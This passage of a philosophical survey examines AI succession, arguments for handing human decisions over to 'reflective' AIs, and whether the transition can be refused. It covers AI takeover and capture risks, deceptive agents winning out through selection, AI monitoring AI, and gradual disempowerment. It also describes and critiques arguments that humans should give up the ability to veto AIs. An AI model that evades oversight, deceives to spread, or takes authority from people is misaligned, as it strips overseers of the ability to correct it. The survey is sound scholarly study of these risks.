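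Torres also counts Amodei among the supporters of extinction, because Amodei wrote that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations. That is weak evidence, since someone can want people to have the option of uploading without wanting everyone else to disappear. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

Whether digitised people would still be "us" depends on what we are, a question Sauchelli discusses in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. Animalists think that each of us is a human organism. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, which lasts as long as enough of its memories, plans, character or consciousness continues. The two views therefore differ on what would count as our extinction.

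| What happens | Animalism | Psychological approach |
|---|---|---|
| Humans evolve into a new species with similar minds | Extinction, unless "us" includes related species | Survival |
| Machinery gradually replaces everything but people's brains | Extinction | Survival |
| Everyone uploads | Extinction | Survival, if a computer can run a human mind |
| A plague kills everyone, and conscious AI systems with similar minds remain | Extinction | Possibly survival |
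| Everyone permanently loses their memories | Survival | Possibly extinction |

Sauchelli points out that people who worry about AI need a definition of "us" that is broad enough to include our evolutionary descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI systems. Animalism easily excludes these systems, but it also implies that a successful operation to save everyone's brain would count as our extinction. On some versions of the psychological approach, even a hostile superintelligence might be one of us.

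The plague row shows why that matters less than it seems. The AI systems that remained might be the same *kind* of thing as the people who died, but none of the dead would have survived as an AI. A man who has lost his family isn't consoled to learn that similar people have moved in next door. Similar minds could at most continue the group, and Scheffler's point about belonging suggests that to do so they would also need the right history with it.

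Sauchelli doubts that an AI system, at least of the current kind, could be one of us, mainly because it isn't clear that a digital system can have the right sort of consciousness. But Sauchelli also isn't persuaded by Finneron-Burns's suggestion that it matters to us that *human bodies* go on achieving things, and wants a stronger reason for caring about this bodily kinship. One reason might be that people feel at home among other humans, though it would be weaker for anyone who had grown up with AI friends.

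### An heir in case of disaster

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider what people should do if climate change or an incurable virus were certain to end humanity. They think that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that people should try to save at least part of it. They suggest that robots could take on particular people's main character traits and their memories, as stories, images, sounds and smells. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to imitate her sick daughter so that it can take the girl's place if she dies.

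There probably wouldn't be enough robots to copy everyone. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that people could settle by voting whom to copy and which traits to keep, so they suggest leaving these choices to an algorithm that would favour traits such as rationality and an aversion to harming others. But people would still have to decide what counts as a good choice when they trained the algorithm, so they couldn't avoid disagreement altogether.

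The robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that much of humanity's value would be lost, but think that some would remain, because the robots could behave morally, add to knowledge and perhaps restart life from simple chemicals. Even a strict welfarist should care about the possibility of restarting life. If the robots had a 1% chance of creating a sentient civilisation as good as ours, they would be worth 1% as much as that civilisation. The value of their kindness to each other is less clear if none of them could feel it.

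In the novel, Josie recovers. Klara, the robot, concludes that what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her, so no robot could have copied it. If Klara is right, a copy of Josie would preserve even less in a world where those people were also dead.

The proposal is also only for emergencies, and having a good fallback in case of disaster isn't a reason to cause one.

### Attachment and great benefits to others

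A critic can accept that people are deeply attached to humanity and still ask why their attachment should outweigh enormous benefits to others. Russian landowners were attached to their estates and their way of life, but that didn't justify keeping serfs.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains Cohen's bias in a way that strengthens this objection. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and severing those attachments hurts, which gives people a reason to keep the things. But if the pain is the only reason to keep humanity, it is a loss of welfare like any other, and a large enough benefit would outweigh it. An AI could also avoid causing the pain by waiting until nobody was attached to humanity any more.

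Giving humanity's survival a fixed value of its own doesn't solve the problem, any more than a fixed multiplier did. In the example with ten living people, survival would have to be worth more than 820 units to outweigh 200 digital minds, and more than 9,820 to outweigh 2,000.

One reply is that people have stronger reasons to preserve some valuable things than to create new ones. Sass thinks this may be intuitive, especially for things with historical significance. The reply supports preserving humanity if the replacement would be a little better, but it is less convincing if the replacement would be a thousand times better. Quigley describes the conservative thesis as covering replacements that are only somewhat more valuable.

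One could also reply that people who value humanity don't treat it as one entry in a calculation. Scheffler makes this point about the asteroid, and it seems true of most people. But he is describing attitudes he shares with many others, and he doesn't claim that everybody has them. Sutton apparently doesn't have them. Scheffler's argument therefore can't show a committed successionist that he is mistaken, though it may show everyone else how much they stand to lose.

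A better reply is that the "others" here are digital minds that nobody has created, and they have no claims yet, unlike the serfs, who existed and had a claim to be free. Unless one holds the total view, attachment therefore doesn't have to outweigh very much at this stage.

The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, while impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it sooner. Our descendants may then face a tragic choice between the two. If he is right, attachment would still be a real reason to continue, but people could no longer assume that continuing was also best for everyone else.

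Timing also affects Cohen's argument. A bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist favours humanity today. If AI systems replaced humanity and built something valuable, the same bias would favour keeping what they had built, even if somebody found a way to bring humans back.

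## Should people hand decisions to AIs that judge better than they do?

Someone can want humanity to survive without wanting humans to run everything. Scott Alexander defends a position of this kind in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He says that supporters of a handover, unlike successionists, put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander finds this view plausible and thinks almost everyone in AI safety rejects succession.

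### The argument from better judgement

The most detailed case for handing decisions to AIs is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog (2026). He argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could surpass humans in virtue, intelligence and speed.

On virtue, he points out that evolution wasn't directed at making people good, whereas developers can build AIs with moral aims in mind. He thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. He suspects he would generally prefer the decisions of Anthropic's model Claude to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to be president. On intelligence, he expects the future to bring very hard problems, such as dividing up space so that settlers don't waste its resources competing, or stopping a small group from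 destroying a whole civilisation. Some of these problems may require decisions faster than any human can think.

The claim about virtue is the weakest of the three. Being pleasant in conversation is easy for an AI and is poor evidence of how it would use power, since many politicians were pleasant before they gained military power and abused it. But the argument is about AIs that people have tested thoroughly, not about today's.

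Handing over at all is one question, and which AIs to choose is another. Bentham's Bulldog wants "reflective" AIs, which take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their priorities because of them. To explain why, he compares three kinds of future:

- In an **optimal world**, somebody uses resources according to the right values.
- In a **compromise world**, somebody uses them according to a compromise among reasonable moral views.
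- In an **unguided world**, nobody steers by any particular set of values, much as now.

He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. He expects a well-run handover to produce the optimal world if there are moral facts and the compromise world if there aren't. He expects the unguided world if there is no handover.

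The gaps are so large because a single moral mistake could waste most of the future, as MacAskill's *Better Futures* argues. For an example from population ethics, suppose a region of space can support either 1,000 digital minds with a well-being of 5 each or 100 with a well-being of 20. On the total view, the larger group is better, by 5,000 to 2,000. On a critical-level view, the value of adding a life is its well-being minus some threshold, so adding a happy life can be bad. If the threshold is 6, the larger group is worth −1,000 and the smaller one 1,400. People who filled the galaxy according to the wrong theory could therefore do enormous harm while believing that they were doing good. Philosophers have worked on this question for decades and still disagree about which theory is right.

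The argument depends most on the ratios Bentham's Bulldog assigns to the values of the three worlds. Suppose the optimal world is worth 100, the middle one 10 and the unguided one 1, and moral facts are as likely to exist as not. A successful handover is then worth 55 on average. If a failed one is worth nothing, handing over beats never doing so once the chance of success is above 2%. That policy would be reckless, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend it. If a failed handover is worth -100, the chance of success has to be above 65%. If failure is worth nothing but an unguided world is worth 50 instead of 1, the chance has to be above 91%. Someone who cares mainly about how life goes for people on Earth might well choose a figure like 50, because most of what an unguided world wastes is very far away.

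Another part of the argument doesn't depend on these ratios. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Evan Williams's challenge to name any society other than our own that did not oppress people over something irrelevant, such as race or religion, launch unnecessary wars, or torture prisoners. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no terrible mistakes. He suggests that ignoring the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about, might be one of our mistakes. Neglecting digital minds might be a future one.

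This seems right, but the history supports a handover less than he suggests. Past societies usually contained people who could see what was wrong, starting with the victims. Slaves needed power, not a wiser judge to tell them about slavery, and so did workers and women who wanted better laws. That is a reason to give digital minds some protection if they turn out to have interests, but also a reason for humans to keep the power that protects their own.

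### What the AIs would have to prove first

Bentham's Bulldog lists six conditions that AIs should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

1. **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives. It could come from their good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from studying their inner workings.
2. **Philosophical aptitude.** They want to find the moral truth, hold some views that people don't, and change their minds when they get new evidence.
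3. **No lock-in.** They don't want to fix whatever they happen to value at the moment.
4. **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he says isn't true of current AIs.
5. **Intelligence.** They are immensely better at thinking than people, not just a bit better.
6. **Testing.** They have made good decisions when less was at stake, for example by running a company. Before they take over everything, there has also been a period in which people made high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

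People already know roughly how to check the last one, but the second is much harder to check. He suggests surveying philosophers or building benchmarks, but a benchmark needs an answer key. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line even if no human understands it, and nothing similar exists for a theory of population ethics. On Forethought's podcast, he discussed training AIs on different standards of evidence to see whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would be some evidence for those conclusions, though AIs that learned from much the same human writing might share its mistakes. The podcast also covered the subtler danger that developers might select against moral conclusions that look weird to them. Their AIs could then confidently agree with them instead of showing where they were wrong, which was the purpose of the exercise.

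In the comments at Forethought, one reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would act on the moral truth if the two differ. Bentham's Bulldog can answer that the AI should be aligned with the wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. But this makes the first condition harder to check, because an AI that was right about something surprising would look just like one that had gone wrong.

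None of the six conditions covers what happens if somebody tampers with the AIs afterwards. Another reader objected that companies and states can rewrite an AI, which nobody can do to a human, so whoever controlled a governing AI would take over every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs controlled by a corporation presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and he favours handing over only to virtuous ones. The reader answered that a company could make its AI virtuous to win people's trust, then take control of it. The reader's argument is stronger, though the essay does propose some safeguards, such as building the AIs in an international project, or acting only on plans that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all agree on. These would make a takeover harder, but conspirators could still target all three.

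### Must values either freeze or drift?

Many people would worry that reflective AIs might end up with values that seem alien to us. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this isn't a special drawback of handing decisions to AIs, because over very long periods values will become alien anyway unless someone locks them in. He compares lock-in to the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share their values. Without it, values will drift towards whatever spreads most efficiently, and he would rather they changed because of good arguments than because of competition.

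The dilemma is a good reply to anyone who imagines that people in a million years would share our values if AI stayed out of it. But it doesn't account for who changes those values or how fast. A woman whose granddaughter gives up the family religion may be sad, but she would object far more if an AI changed everybody's religion in ten years. People can also fix some values and leave the rest open to change, as constitutions do. Bentham's Bulldog says this amounts to his own compromise, in which something like current human values govern the space around Earth and reflective AIs make the decisions further out. The two are not quite the same, because his compromise fixes many values only near Earth, while people could fix a single value everywhere by banning torture.

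Several steps of his case survive if there are no moral facts, but not all of them do.

| Step | Does it need moral facts? |
|---|---|
| AIs could be kinder, cleverer and faster than people | No |
| Reflective AIs would find and create the optimal world | Yes, unless "the right values" just means one's own |
| A compromise world is far better than an unguided one | No, but reasonable views have to agree on enough |
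| Values will drift unless somebody locks them in | No, this is a prediction |
| If people's values conflict with what is good, they should follow what is good | Yes |

The third row matters most to anyone who doubts that moral facts exist. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that after ideal reflection 50% of people would accept the total view, 30% a person-affecting view and 20% a critical-level view. The AI would then act as if it were a parliament with seats in those proportions. He admits that it is unclear how good the result would be by each theory's standards, and the earlier numbers show why. Suppose the parliament divides up space. The total view's supporters fill half of it with minds at 5, the critical-level view's supporters fill a fifth with minds at 20, and the rest stays empty. By critical-level standards, this compromise is worth an average of −220 per region, which is worse than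 leaving space alone. The parties could try to find a better bargain, but the total view's supporters would have to give up a lot.

### Alexander's five versions

Alexander treats government as a service that people may automate, as they have automated others. Nobody feels oppressed because software sets the traffic lights. But drivers still choose where they are going, and a government also decides what goals a society should pursue. If AIs only carried out what people had decided, that would be ordinary automation. Most of the dispute is about letting AIs choose the goals.

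In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) has trouble finding a concrete account of what a handover would look like, and turns to Alexander because he presents several versions. Parekh lists five versions, whose names allude to familiar kinds of rule and so suggest what people would keep under each.

| Version | What the name suggests | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | A guardian like Turkey's army, which overthrew elected governments in the name of Kemal Atatürk's republic and later returned power to civilians | Ordinary politics, within limits that the AI guards |
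| President Claude | An AI in elected office | Elections, courts and the chance to choose somebody else |
| Parliament of Angels | Many good AIs that debate and make the laws | Their private lives, and some protection from any one AI's mistakes |
| Night Watchman | The minimal state of political philosophy, which prevents violence, theft and fraud and does little else | Nearly everything except the use of force |
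| God | A godlike AI that chooses the direction for itself and for humanity | Whatever the AI decides to leave them |

How much an AI decides is a separate question from whether people can get rid of it. A president decides a great deal but can lose the next election. If only the night watchman may use force, nobody can dismiss it, even though it decides very little. A guardian has to judge for itself when somebody has crossed the line, so it may not be the mildest arrangement, even though it stays out of daily politics. Turkey's generals, for example, overthrew the prime minister in 1960 and later hanged him.

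Teslo understands Alexander to favour the fifth version. Alexander would let a godlike AI decide if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, and he suggests they might as well prompt it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". This depends on people being able to establish that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo doubts they ever could. With an elected AI, they could be wrong about its character and correct the mistake four years later.

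### Being right and being in charge

Someone building AI at a big lab told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of this view. She objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. It is hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also asks how people would stay useful to each other.

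A reader at Forethought answered this kind of objection by separating control over one's own life from humanity's control over the big questions. Most people have never had any control over the big questions, and they might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius" than under today's governments. That is plausible as long as the emperor stays benevolent, but people without power could do little if it didn't. Another reader replied with a passage from the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, in which a marsh pheasant has to walk ten steps for a bite of food and a hundred for a drink but would still rather not live in a cage where somebody treats it like a king.

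Jack Despain Zhou (2026) argues more generally, in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, that every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so none has a single set of wishes that somebody else could carry out for it. In his view, no settlement can let all these wills win, so a permanent peace would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He therefore denies that any single force could be trusted with authority over everybody, and states for the record, "I do not consent".

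Zhou's argument is about permanent authority. Every government has authority over people who disagree with it, but the losers of an election can win the next one. The argument is therefore a strong objection to the "God" version, and to any parliament of moral theories that fixed its seats forever, but a much weaker one to an AI that had to stand for re-election. Zhou also claims that everybody who seeks power puts their own interests first. That is a fair generalisation about humans, whom evolution made that way, but Bentham's Bulldog would say that AIs might be free of that tendency.

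The political philosopher David Estlund gives a reason to resist even an AI that has no interests of its own. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he discusses the old argument that the wise should rule, which he breaks into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others which ones those are.
3. So those people should have authority over the rest.

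Estlund accepts the first two claims but denies that the third follows. Even if an expert is right, we can still ask what gives her authority over others. A dietitian knows what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to take away his biscuits. Estlund thinks authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will always disagree about who is wise.

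If an AI recommended rebuilding nature to spare wild animals from suffering, a utilitarian might think it wise, while a conservationist might think it unwise. Both could be reasonable, so neither has to accept the other's choice of ruler.

Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. He points out that people don't let children vote and wouldn't want those who know nothing about cancer to vote on which treatments to develop. Even if participation matters in itself, he thinks the stakes of handing decisions to AIs outweigh it. He cites Bostrom's figure of perhaps a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, and argues that a handover would benefit at least billions of beings for each human who lost influence. He also describes representative democracy as a kind of handover, since voters let politicians decide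 for them.

The last comparison helps Estlund more than it helps Bentham's Bulldog, because voters didn't choose their politicians by finding out who was wisest, and they can remove them. But Estlund's argument doesn't rule out giving an AI authority by a fair procedure. He also thinks that people sometimes come under an authority they never accepted. After a plane crash, for example, a flight attendant organising help for the injured may tell a passenger what to do, and the passenger has a duty to obey even without agreeing to it, because refusing to agree would be wrong. People might have a similar duty to obey an AI in an emergency that only it could manage. But the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, so this would justify something like temporary guardianship by an AI, and hardly godlike authority.

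In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that rule by algorithm threatens the legitimacy of public decisions because it leaves people less able to take part in them or even understand them. Suppose an AI closes a town's hospital for reasons that involve 40,000 factors, too many for anyone to hold in mind. The decision may be excellent, but the residents can't argue with it and can only choose whether to trust it. Human officials are often opaque too, and a good AI could at least explain itself patiently. But a simple explanation would leave out most of the factors, and the residents wouldn't know whether it left out important ones. Danaher thought it would be hard either to resist this kind of rule or to make it acceptable.

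### Caring about the good, or about particular things

Suppose an AI discovers that what is best isn't what people wanted. Whether they should mind depends on what they cared about. Philosophers distinguish caring about the good *de dicto*, which means caring about whatever turns out to be good, from caring about it *de re*, which means caring about particular things that are in fact good. An environmentalist may love forests and not want to find out whether something else matters more. If an AI proved to her that the best use of the land was a data centre full of blissful minds, she might understand the proof and still want the forest.

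Bentham's Bulldog replies that the environmentalist could keep the forest under a deal that reserved the region around Earth for ordinary human purposes, and that the default future might treat forests badly too. He also doubts that many people fit the description, because those who believe in moral facts usually care about them.

His most interesting reply is that we have reason to do what we would want to do if we knew more. Someone about to drink a glass of poison has a reason not to, even if she doesn't know about the poison. Similarly, if people would care about the blissful minds after ideal reflection, they have a reason to care now.

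One reader of the essay had an AI criticise it and posted the result, which contains a good answer to this. The drinker still ultimately wants to stay alive after learning about the poison, whereas moral reflection might change what the environmentalist ultimately wants. She can accept correction about how to protect forests without agreeing to become someone who no longer loves them. Unless there are moral facts that give her a reason to change, she needn't regard her later self as better informed.

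The philosopher Michael Smith went further and argued that good people aren't mainly moved by the good *de dicto*, meaning the desire to do whatever is right. A good father looks after his son because he loves him, not because he has concluded that he should. Someone who cared only about rightness as such would seem cold. This also makes a purely reflective AI less attractive as a ruler, since it would be kind to people only as long as its philosophy supported kindness.

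But someone who cared only about particular things could never find out that they were the wrong things to care about. Plenty of decent slaveholders must have loved their families, their churches and their land, but they weren't willing to ask whether slavery was wrong and to give it up if it was. So people seem to need both an attachment to particular things and a willingness to question it, and they would presumably want both in an AI that governed them.

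Bentham's Bulldog thinks people who don't believe in moral facts needn't worry that reflection would push an AI towards a neat theory that nobody likes. If reason requires consistency, they should want the AI to be consistent, and if it doesn't, a good philosopher wouldn't insist on it. That is fair if the AI is a good philosopher by their standards, but one that merely liked neat theories could do a lot of damage before anybody noticed.

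### The AI that concludes people should not exist

In 2017, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a thought experiment that is awkward for both sides of this question. People build a superintelligence and come to accept it as an authority on ethics as well as on facts. It is benevolent, respects the values they gave it, and understands their minds better than they do. It sees that conscious life on Earth contains far more suffering than people admit, and that they fail to admit this because evolution gave them a powerful bias towards staying alive. It also sees that nobody can suffer from not existing. It therefore concludes that never existing would be in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and it acts on this conclusion out of compassion. Metzinger did not intend the scenario as a forecast.

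This AI might meet all six conditions. It isn't scheming, it has changed its mind for reasons, and it holds some views that people don't. Bentham's Bulldog writes that if AIs discover moral truths, people ought to follow them. So if the AI is right, he seems committed to going along with it. Reserving part of space for humans doesn't solve the problem, because the AI thinks life is bad for the humans who live it, including those who would live on the reserve.

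He could say that the AI must have made a mistake, and many philosophers would agree. The fact that nobody suffers from not existing doesn't show that a life with plenty of joy is a misfortune. But anyone who overrules the AI for this reason is preferring their own judgement to that of a better judge, which he argued people shouldn't do.

A supporter of handover can treat a shocking conclusion as evidence that the AI may be flawed. Suppose that 95% of the AIs that pass every test are sound and 5% have a hidden flaw. If 1% of the sound AIs and 40% of the flawed ones would reach Metzinger's conclusion, an AI that reaches it has only about a 32% chance of being sound. People could therefore reasonably reject its advice to die out, even if they trusted it on nearly everything else.

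If an AI recommends something that people are confident no sound AI would recommend, they can conclude that the AI is faulty, just as they would doubt a trusted doctor who suddenly recommended removing a healthy leg. But this method rejects shocking truths along with shocking errors. A slaveholder in 1800 who was confident that no sound AI would condemn slavery could have used it to dismiss an AI that did. The method is easiest to defend when the proposed action can't be undone, as with human extinction, since people who wrongly reject the AI's conclusion can accept it later.

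Teslo and Zhou would have no trouble refusing the AI, because self-determination means that humans may say no whatever it has concluded. Their position is harder to defend if the AI is right, since every couple that has a baby is then imposing a bad life on somebody who never agreed to it, and a right to run one's own life doesn't obviously include a right to do that. Estlund's distinction still helps here. The AI may be right about babies without having any authority to prevent them, just as a doctor who knows that a couple will pass on a terrible disease may warn them but may not sterilise them. But people who reject rule by AI would still have to listen to its argument.

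Alexander's versions would also lead to different outcomes in this case. An AI that people had asked to arrange the world as it saw fit would go ahead. An AI serving as a night watchman would have no authority over births, and an AI presidential candidate that campaigned for extinction would probably lose the election.

### Advice without authority

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there should be a period in which humans make decisions with advice from superhuman AIs, as a president does with an adviser. This might seem to offer most of the benefits of better judgement with much less of the danger. In chess, too, there was a time when a human and a computer together could beat a stronger computer. But he thinks this period should end. If AIs judge better than people, they will usually be right when the two disagree, so giving humans a veto would be like letting a complete beginner veto the moves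 of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

Letting people veto AI decisions might lead to more mistakes than letting AIs decide alone. In an invented example, people would get 60 of 100 important decisions right on their own, and AIs would get 95 right. When AIs only advise, people accept the advice in 80 cases, and it is right in 79 of them. People overrule the AI in the other 20 cases, where the AI is right 16 times and the people are right four times. People with a veto therefore get 83 decisions right, 12 fewer than the AIs would alone.

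| Who decides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 60 |
| People with AI advisers | 83 |
| AIs | 95 |

Advice alone secures 23 of the 35 extra right decisions, about two-thirds, but the decisions may not be equally important. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to reject the advice that matters most, because they have already corrected the mistakes they didn't mind correcting. People who conclude that they shouldn't eat meat mostly go on eating it. He thinks they would probably ignore an AI that told them they were neglecting wild animals or digital minds. So the decisions lost when people reject advice could include nearly all the value.

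The four could matter just as much. If one of them is the decision to reject Metzinger's AI, the veto was worth having. The chess analogy leaves this out, because people agree on what counts as winning at chess and no single move can end chess forever. The beginner in the analogy also has nothing at stake. If Carlsen were betting her house on the game, she would have every right to stop it, however good his moves were.

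Speed is a bigger problem for advice. A committee can't consider an attack that unfolds in seconds. But people can authorise a response in advance, as they do with the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor, and keep their veto for decisions that take longer, such as how to settle the galaxy.

AIs that only advise can also rule in practice. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* borrows a distinction from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo between letting AIs make the decisions and being in a position where they could betray you. If AIs write the briefings, run the computers and check each other's work, a president who signs every document still makes the decisions but already relies on the AIs' honesty. So using AIs only as advisers still requires something close to the first of the six conditions, though a mistake about whether it holds may be easier to survive.

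People could instead hand over authority and keep the right to take it back. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. He argues that irreversibility counts against human rule too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods and might do so again if they stayed in charge. Since either side may later transfer power to the other, he doesn't find it obvious that leaving it with humans is less risky than giving it to AIs.

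In general, waiting seems less risky than handing decisions over now, because people who wait can usually hand them over later. Whether AIs would hand power back depends on their character, which people might have got wrong. A law requiring them to return it wouldn't help much if they controlled the police.

Keeping a handover reversible also conflicts with protecting it from capture. If people can switch off or rewrite a governing AI, a faction might do so in their name, but removing that power would leave nobody able to correct the AI. The podcast described the choice as one between reversibility and "tying ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. But Ulysses knew that the song would end and that his crew would then untie him, whereas people who made a handover irreversible would have no such assurance.

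*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* is more hopeful about getting power back. It suggests that the first governing AIs should pursue modest goals by conservative means, slowing things down and interviewing people about their values, and leave projects such as settling space until somebody understands those values better. They might then return decisions to humans, so people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions in the meantime. A commenter replied that keeping the institutions wouldn't be enough, because people would lose the skill to run them. Nobody would notice the loss if the AIs governed well. Reviewing somebody else's plan isn't the same as making one under pressure, and a reviewer can go on sounding competent long after losing the ability to plan.

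People could, in principle, keep their ability to make important decisions by practising it. Airlines make pilots practise handling emergencies that most of them will never face. A society with AI rulers could likewise leave some real decisions to humans, such as how to run a few cities, and accept that they would sometimes do worse than the AIs. These losses would recur every year, and the practice would look wasteful for as long as things went well.

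Some people at the AI companies hope to avoid a handover. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, discusses a proposal by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. Mowshowitz likes Barak's post but points out that the proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or would soon fail.

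## Can such a transition be chosen or refused at all?

Not building superintelligence is an option only if people have some control over which technologies get built, and many people who work on AI doubt that they do. There are four main positions:

1. AI will come to dominate civilisation whatever people do.
2. People can shape an AI-dominated future, but they can't refuse it.
3. People can refuse it if enough of them coordinate.
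4. It will come about through many small choices, although nobody ever chooses it as a whole.

Sutton's case for succession relies on the first, though he also thinks people can make the change go better or worse. The fourth is compatible with any of the others, because it describes how the transition would happen, not whether anyone could stop it. But it makes refusal harder, because if nobody ever proposes a handover, people never have an occasion to refuse one.

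### Arguments that nobody can stop it

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks bases his forecast on natural selection, which can act on things that aren't alive. He argues that AI systems meet its conditions: they vary, they pass on traits to later systems, and some variants spread better than others because companies copy successful designs and drop the rest.

Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can also commit profitable crimes, so the second company usually earns slightly more and other companies copy it. A developer that builds kinder agents doesn't change the result, because it loses business to developers that don't build them. Countries that refuse to give AIs more responsibility likewise lose out to countries that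 agree to.

Ruthless agents would need only a small advantage to outnumber honest ones. If 1% of agents are ruthless and each leaves 10% more copies than an honest agent does, the ruthless ones will be in the majority after 49 generations. That would take more than a thousand years for humans, but less than a year if companies replaced their agents every week.

But people can also do the selecting. Wolves that bit people may have done well in the forest, but people decided which dogs had puppies, and most dogs are friendly. Customers and governments could similarly refuse to buy or permit ruthless agents. However, deception also helps an agent to spread, so people who select for honesty may get agents that are good at seeming honest. Hendrycks still thinks people could counteract selection by designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what AIs can do, and building institutions that encourage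 cooperation. He is therefore warning about what competition will do if people don't restrain it, so his argument is closer to the third position than to the first.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend something much closer to fatalism. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Their argument goes roughly like this:

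1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon invents it.
2. People can give up a technology if it has good substitutes or brings only slow benefits, but not if it quickly gives its users an overwhelming advantage.
3. AI that does whole jobs will give its users such an advantage. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.
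4. So somebody will build it, and bans can only delay this.

To support the first step, they point out that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876.

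When several people are working on the same invention, as Bell and Gray were on the telephone, it is usually useless for one of them to hold back. Their case doesn't show what would happen if nearly everyone capable of inventing something agreed not to, because both men wanted a telephone.

*Technocalvinism* is a reply to Mechanize by Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that wants AI to assist people instead of replacing them. Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used carts. One could answer that Mexico City has plenty of cars today, but Drago thinks that kind of answer makes the claim unfalsifiable, since any missing technology can be counted as not having arrived yet and any abandoned one as not important enough. His objection is only partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues do say in advance which technologies people can't resist. However, so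 few technologies have ever met their description that the rule is hard to test.

Drago's better example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it for years before it could compete with coal, and now it often can. They changed how people met their demand for energy without abolishing that demand. Commercial interests can also influence which technology wins. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have run on gas. They use electric motors largely because the power industry influenced customers decades ago.

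The Mechanize argument is also about work, and somebody could accept that AI will do every job without accepting that it will run civilisation. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the same dispute, argues that automation is inevitable but that its inevitability isn't what curtails human agency. A society without human workers could still have human voters, owners and judges, though it is unclear whether they would keep any power once nobody needed their work.

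### How power could drift away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people probably couldn't choose or refuse such a transition, even if no AI sought power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems need people in order to work, and that AI would remove this need.

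Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make things people want because people have money, which most of them get by working. If AI does the work, workers no longer get that money. A company that insists on human oversight becomes slower than its rivals. Students stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which increases the need to use AI for those jobs.

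People might still get richer for a while. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people decide how to spend 90 of them. Later it produces 1,000, and they decide how to spend 180. They are twice as rich, but the share of output they control has fallen from 90% to 18%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, people may be unable to pay for heating even with twice their old income, which would be absolute disempowerment.

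**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful they can be. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for example, dies out unless it keeps finding converts. If AI systems write and read most text, an idea could be bad for every human and still spread. A small early example began in 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies slipped into the same character with little prompting.

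Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives them a strong reason not to treat everyone terribly. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. AI could make every state more like this, and if it replaced soldiers, governments would no longer need people who are willing to fire on a crowd. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how society should adapt to AI, has the same worry. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he adds that people could be losing their power even while they continue to vote.

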